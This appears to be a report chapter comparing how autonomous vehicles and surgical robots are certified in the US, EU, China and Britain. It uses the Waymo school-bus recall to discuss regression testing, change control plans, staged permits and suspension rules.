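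NHTSA expects companies that apply for an exemption to submit a safety case, testing details and emergency plans, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car without a steering wheel needs an exemption, but most robotaxis don't, because they are ordinary cars with added sensors and already comply with the standards. The federal government may therefore never see the safety cases for most robotaxis.

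Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals either, but Tesla certified that the car met every standard instead of applying for an exemption. It began commercial rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. The next day, NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that the agency wants to know whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to such a car. The audit could keep the Cybercab off the road, but it isn't designed to assess how well the car drives.

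### The planned American tests

NHTSA's plan to test behavioural competencies is closer to an exam. The Department of Transportation's regulatory agenda of 7 July 2026 includes the plan and calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The agency also intends to find measures that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency. If it finds them, they could begin to show whether exam scores predict crashes, which existing evidence does not settle. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) says the plan is at the earliest stage, before a proposed rule, and may not be finished under the current administration.

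NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a Federal Register notice of 31 July, requests comments on guidance for companies that want exemptions, but does not propose an exam. On performance requirements, it reports only that the agency announced the start of a rulemaking in March, and it lists no competencies, tests or pass marks. A three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry consortium is supposed to gather data for the first standards.

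Under a change described in the notice, a company that receives an exemption now starts with limited permission to operate, and NHTSA can expand it as the system improves. This resembles the staged driving licence that Sivak and Schoettle described in 2015, except that the vehicle takes no set test before each expansion.

American law would also make it difficult to use secret test cases in any future exam, because a federal standard must be objective and a manufacturer must be able to find out in advance whether its vehicle complies. NHTSA could publish ranges of speeds and distances and choose the exact values later, as it already does in its standard for automatic emergency braking. But under self-certification, the manufacturer would decide that its car had passed, and the government might test the car only after it was on sale.

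States fill some of the gap. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues compared ten jurisdictions in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a declaration by the company and reports afterwards. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require companies to get permission before operating, although Texas asks for few details and the District still requires a human behind the wheel. California has the most elaborate system, with separate stages for testing and deployment and permits from two agencies required to carry passengers.

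*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes several proposals that had reached Congress by the end of July 2026. The Transportation Department asked for compulsory safety management systems, higher limits on exempted vehicles, and a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. A House committee had advanced a framework for automated trucks and buses. A separate bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for how automated vehicles behave around emergency crews. Mullin's bill comes closest to requiring an exam, but it covers only one skill. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

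### How surgical robots reach the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes for a new surgical device.

The most common route is clearance under section 510(k) of the device law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or make the new device less safe or effective. The evidence usually consists of engineering tests and software documents, sometimes with tests on animals or cadavers. Most applications don't include a clinical trial. The da Vinci robot entered general surgery this way in 2000. Monogram, whose autonomous knee robot is in trials in India, received clearance in March 2025 for a version that relies more on the surgeon.

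The second route, called De Novo, is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no older equivalent. The manufacturer must show, often with some clinical data, that the benefits probably outweigh the risks. The third, premarket approval, is for the highest-risk devices. The FDA requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which usually means a clinical trial. It also normally inspects the manufacturer's facilities. On any route, a company needs the FDA's permission and an ethics board's approval before it tries a risky device on patients.

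Clearance by similarity differs from an exam because the new device is compared with an older product instead of a fixed pass mark. If the older device was mediocre, the new one can be mediocre too. Small differences can also add up. Suppose each new model injures 10% more patients than the one before, and nobody notices because the change is so small. After five generations, the injury rate will be 61% higher, although every model was judged equivalent to its predecessor.

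Similarly, the FDA cleared a metal-on-metal artificial hip without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the hip back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The manufacturer recalled it in 2010, after about one patient in eight had needed it replaced within five years.

A robot that decides for itself where to cut would raise new questions of safety, so the first one should need De Novo or premarket approval. The second could be a bigger problem, because if the first went through De Novo, a competitor could claim equivalence to it despite having trained its network on different patients. The retinal models showed that systems with equal scores on familiar data can behave quite differently on unfamiliar data.

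When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can already set "special controls" that every later device of the same type must meet, including particular performance tests. It could use them to require every gallbladder robot to pass an anatomy test like the one in the illustrative exam, using the same sealed recordings. This would effectively be a certification exam, and it would probably not need a new law.

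### Medical devices in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, private organisations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk devices. They audit the manufacturer's quality system and review its technical file, which must include a clinical evaluation. Manufacturers of devices in the highest risk class must also run a clinical investigation, unless one of the regulation's exceptions applies.

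That class includes treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The regulation's examples include automated defibrillators, which use the heart's rhythm to determine whether to give a shock. A robot that identified the bile duct on camera and selected where to clip would plausibly fall into the same class. A surgeon-controlled robot normally would not, so greater autonomy could bring a stricter review in Europe.

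The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in devices that need a notified body. Developers must use training and test data that represent the people and settings where the system will work, keep logs and design for human oversight. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act does not define for surgery. These requirements were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from the group of products to which they apply directly. The device regulation applies whether or not these proposals are adopted.

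### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who checks | What they check | When | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | National approval authority | Safety management, safety case, some tests | Before sale, once in force | A competent and careful driver, with no single figure |
| EU vehicle approval | Approval authority or its technical service | Documents, company, track and road tests | Before sale | No more risk than manual driving, plus limits for some hazards |
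| China, GB 44721 | Government and third-party testers | Company, safety dossier, simulated and real tests | Before sale, from July 2027 | A competent and attentive driver, plus requirements for each scenario |
| Britain | Government | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Before use without a driver, once in force | A careful and competent driver |
| US vehicle standards | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if it has doubts | The vehicle's equipment and crash protection | Before sale, with audits later | None for the driving software |
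| FDA 510(k) | FDA | Comparison with an older device | Before sale | Substantial equivalence |
| FDA De Novo | FDA | Laboratory tests, often clinical data | Before sale | Benefits probably outweigh risks |
| FDA premarket approval | FDA | Clinical trials, manufacturing | Before sale | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| EU device approval | Notified body | Quality system, technical file, clinical evaluation | Before sale | Acceptable balance of benefit and risk |

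### Licensing medical AI like a clinician

An American surgeon needs a state licence, years of residency and permission from each hospital for each type of operation. The FDA approves the surgeon's instruments, but it does not regulate how doctors practise. As long as a surgeon supervises the robot, the surgeon's credentials and the FDA's review together cover the whole operation. If the robot worked alone, the FDA would review it as a machine, but no medical board would judge whether it was fit to practise, because state laws allow only licensed people to perform surgery and provide no way to license software.

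Some researchers want to create an exam for medical AI. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman and colleagues, 2025) suggests adapting clinician licensing to AI that does clinical work, with tests of competence, a defined scope of practice and continuing oversight. *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems* (Rajpurkar and Topol, 2025) also uses doctors' training as a model. Both proposals mainly concern software that can answer almost any medical question. Device rules suit such software badly because they require a manufacturer to state what a device is for and test it for that use.

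Politicians have started with prescriptions. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised the system and the state allowed it. The bill does not include an exam. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software works without that check. If all 250 were correct, the zero-failure formula would rule out error rates above about 1.2%. An error rate of 1.2% may be good enough for renewing an allergy drug, but it is four times the rate at which surgeons injure the bile duct.

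A clinician's licence also works partly as a deterrent, because a surgeon who hides a mistake risks losing it and, with it, a career. Software can't be deterred this way, so a licence for AI would have to put the developer's business at risk instead. It would also need to be narrower than a doctor's. Skill at one operation may not carry over to another, so a surgical robot would need a licence for one operation in specified kinds of patient, which is close to what a device regulator already grants. The FDA could add the exam and the supervised period as conditions of approval, leaving broader licences for systems whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

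## When does a pass stop being valid?

A pass covers one trained version of a system, under the conditions the examiner tested. It can become out of date for three reasons.

| What changes | In driving | In surgery |
|---|---|---|
| The system | An update alters how the car predicts other drivers | The maker retrains the network that finds the bile duct |
| The place | Service starts in a city whose school buses have different lights | A hospital with different cameras buys the robot |
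| The world | A new kind of scooter becomes popular | Surgeons switch to a new type of clip |

A developer knows in advance when it will release an update or enter a new city, so a regulator can require a new test first. Changes in the world often come without notice, so someone has to monitor the system in use to detect them.

### How a small update can undo a skill

A neural network uses many of the same internal numbers for different skills, so retraining it on more cyclists can make it worse at recognising school buses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Engineers reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training data, but that mainly protects the skills those examples cover.

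An update can improve a system's average score even if the system now fails some cases it used to pass. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 test cases and the new one fails 80. The update may have fixed 70 of the old failures and introduced 50 new ones.

A part that nobody retrained can also start to fail when another part starts sending it different information. Something like this happened to Waymo in 2025.

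### The school-bus recall

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after the release, a car would stop or slow down for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drive on because its software wrongly classified it as blocking the bus. The priority feature existed before the August release but had not caused this behaviour until then.

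Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that cameras mounted on the buses recorded the violations in Austin. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events.

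Between 5 and 17 November the company installed an update that stopped the cars from prioritizing the bus's progress over its stop signals. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The last installation came eight weeks after the first known case. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA cites, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. None of the cars hit anyone, so crash counts would not have revealed the fault.

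Violations continued after the update. Austin's school district reported five after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November, though some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reports at least four after the update.

At least one of the later violations involved a mistake by a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. An exam that covered only the software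 would have missed this failure, so the remote staff need testing too.

There may also have been an earlier cause. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations "since May 2025". If the first happened in May, the August release cannot have caused it.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The update may well have fixed the fault Waymo found but left other ways for a car to pass a stopped bus.

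### What a regression test can catch

A regression test runs a new version of a system on old test cases to check that nothing has got worse. It reliably catches a fault that appears every time in a situation the test includes. It can miss faults that appear only occasionally, and it cannot catch faults in situations the test leaves out.

The school-bus fault was probably rare enough for a small random test to miss. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 3,000 a week, they met about 21,000 between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo linked 12 citations from that period to the fault. Even if there were ten violations for every citation, only about one encounter in 180 involved a violation. A test of 100 random encounters would then have had a 57% chance of finding none.

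A better method is to run both versions on a much larger set of cases and review every case where they behave differently. On the same assumptions, a week of school-bus encounters would have contained about 17 failures. Recorded traffic limits this method, because recorded vehicles cannot react when the new version does something the old one did not.

Knowing which part of the software changed also helps. But in some newer "end-to-end" driving systems, one AI model does everything from perception to decisions, so an examiner can't limit the retest to one component. Japan has asked the UN working group on automated driving to consider whether such systems need their own rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

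### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The earlier calculation for a new driving version depended on how strongly the assessor believed that it was at least as safe as the old one. Comparing the two versions directly can replace some of that belief with measurement. If *b* is the share of cases in which the new version fails and the old one does not, then

*p*(new) ≤ *p*(old) + *b*.

Suppose a surgical robot has completed 1,000 operations without clipping the wrong structure, and its maker retrains the network that identifies the anatomy. The examiner runs both versions on 3,000 new recorded operations. The two versions disagree in 60, and an expert panel finds that the new version was right or harmlessly different in all of them.

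Based on the 1,000 operations, *p*(old) is at most 0.37%, and based on the 3,000 recordings, *b* is at most 0.12%, each with 97.5% confidence. The new version's failure rate is therefore below 0.49%, with at least 95% confidence. Without the old record, the examiner would need about 610 faultless operations on patients to show the same thing.

This works only if the recordings resemble future operations and the panel can recognise a mistake. It also assumes that the new version would receive the same camera views as the old one. That assumption is reasonable for a network that only labels structures, but not for one that controls the dissection, since different movements expose the anatomy differently.

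The examiner should compare each update with the version that performed the 1,000 operations. If the examiner compares it with the previous update instead, small losses could add up, as they can under 510(k) clearance.

### The FDA's change control plans

The maker of a cleared device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has let the maker make such changes without a new review if the FDA has already reviewed them in a predetermined change control plan submitted with the device.

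The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three things:

- a description of each planned change, specific enough to test
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination

The maker must also explain whether updates install automatically and whether every hospital gets the same version. It can release an update without another review if the update follows the plan and meets the pass marks. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, and the maker cannot use a plan to give the device a new intended use.

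For the gallbladder robot in the illustrative exam, a plan could cover retraining the anatomy network on recordings from more hospitals. Allowing the robot to operate on patients with acute inflammation, or to clip without the surgeon's approval, should require a new review.

The law also limits gradual drift between products. A competitor that claims equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one updated under the plan.

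The main weakness is that the maker usually runs the tests itself. Here too, the FDA could require a test on an outside body's sealed recordings. Plans also suit occasional updates better than a robot that keeps learning from each operation, which never stays the same long enough to test. King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (2026) describes a paper that criticizes approval of a fixed design as a poor fit for adaptive systems and calls for reforms to licensing and to surveillance after approval. In the meantime, a maker can collect data from operations, retrain the network separately and release tested updates.

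### Monitoring under the UN rules

UN Regulation 185 will require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report "critical and significant occurrences", and will require the vehicles to record safety data, according to Connected Automated Driving, a European information site. The definition of an occurrence matters because a duty to report only collisions would not have covered Waymo's school-bus violations. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed more measurable criteria for classifying occurrences. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, such as when a power cut stranded Waymos across San Francisco.

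The Commission has also studied warning signs that might appear before anyone gets hurt. One is the distance to the vehicle ahead. In an American collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, this measure would pick out the crash about 88% of the time when given one crash and one stretch of normal driving. But the drivers in that collection were human, and following distance would not flag a car that passes a stopped school bus on an empty street.

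UN vehicle approvals apply to a particular type of vehicle, and the regulations usually set out what happens when the manufacturer changes that type. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, has sections on identifying software and on modifying an approved type. Under the usual procedure, the manufacturer notifies the authority of a change that affects the approval. The authority can then extend the approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to check whether each software update affects an approved system.

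The manufacturer therefore makes the first judgement and can get it wrong in good faith. Waymo's August update changed how the cars predicted other road users, and a careful engineer might not have expected it to affect whether they stopped for school buses. A safer rule would require manufacturers to compare the old and new versions on a fixed set of essential skills before every release, whatever the update was meant to change.

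The United States has no approval to extend, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows what records an examiner needs. The agency asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which software version the car was running at each incident, and what relevant changes the company had made since March 2020. A regulator could require these records from the start.

### A learner's licence for machines

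Learner drivers start under supervision and gain freedom in steps. A robotaxi permit could work in a similar way.

| Stage | Permission | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 20 cars with safety drivers in one district, in daylight | The cars handle 1,000 stopped school buses without the driver having to step in |
| Restricted | 50 driverless cars in the same district, in dry weather | They drive 800,000 miles without an injury crash |
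| Citywide | 500 cars at any hour, in ordinary rain | They handle 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation, and their injury rate stays below the human average |
| New city | Back to the supervised stage, with a shorter test | Local skills match those in the first city |

Average human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 3.8 reported injury crashes per million miles, so if a car drives 800,000 miles without one, we can be 95% confident that its rate is lower. Even a car as good as Waymo's would have only a 59% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, so the permit should specify in advance how many more miles a car must drive after having one.

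Counting encounters is better than counting months. A trial that ran from June to August would include very few school buses.

Companies already expand in stages, but the stages do not always relate to safety. Zoox offered free rides before federal regulators allowed it to charge, although charging a fare does not change how well a car drives. InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work* reports that Zoox could take paying customers only in Las Vegas at first.

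### When to suspend permission

A company can narrow its operational design domain quickly, as Waymo did in 2026. On 20 April, one of its empty cars detected flood water on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo stopped operating at times and places with a high risk of such floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

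Waymo's experience with freeway construction shows how hard it is to decide when a suspension should end. In April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving after six incidents in which its cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix. The restrictions were to last until the cars could better recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Before lifting a restriction like this, an examiner should test the cars on many kinds of roadworks in several cities, not just the kind that caused the first incidents.

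In a dispute about school buses, Waymo refused a request from Austin's school district to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off hours. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Waymos "were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

A permit could settle such disputes in advance by listing what triggers a suspension and how far it extends. For example, it could bar a fleet from streets near schools at the start and end of the school day after two school-bus violations within 30 days. Under that rule, Waymo's restriction would have begun in late September 2025, seven weeks before the company finished installing its update.

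But a fixed number becomes too strict as a fleet grows. If a fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses a week and illegally passes one in 10,000, it will break the two-violation rule in about 37% of 30-day periods. For a large fleet, the trigger should be the rate of violations per encounter. A serious enough event, such as driving on with a pedestrian under the car or hiding a crash from investigators, can still justify suspension on its own.

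### Is the public part of the test?

Staged deployment exposes people to a system that is still being tested, and pedestrians and schoolchildren never agreed to that. Its defenders reply that learner drivers also practise among the public, and that no laboratory can supply all the evidence. The comparison with learners is limited, because a faulty update can reach thousands of cars in a few weeks rather than just one, and because the company earns money from the trial.

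A closer parallel is in medical research, where American rules allow some trials of emergency treatment on patients too ill to consent. The researchers must consult the community, publish their plans and results, and have an independent committee watch the data. The treatment must also offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit.

Defenders of staged deployment commonly want trained safety drivers at the start, public reports of incidents and mileage, insurance for anyone injured, and a regulator with the power to stop the trial. They also want evidence before each expansion that the cars will not make the roads more dangerous. The regulator should require this evidence separately for pedestrians and cyclists, as with the pass mark.

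Local people should also have some say over when and where the trial runs. Keeping robotaxis away from school buses for a few hours a day would be a small inconvenience to a company, which could still collect evidence elsewhere.

Surgical patients can consent, but their consent doesn't mean much unless the surgeon tells them how many operations the current version of the robot has performed, how often a supervisor had to step in, and what has changed since the last update.
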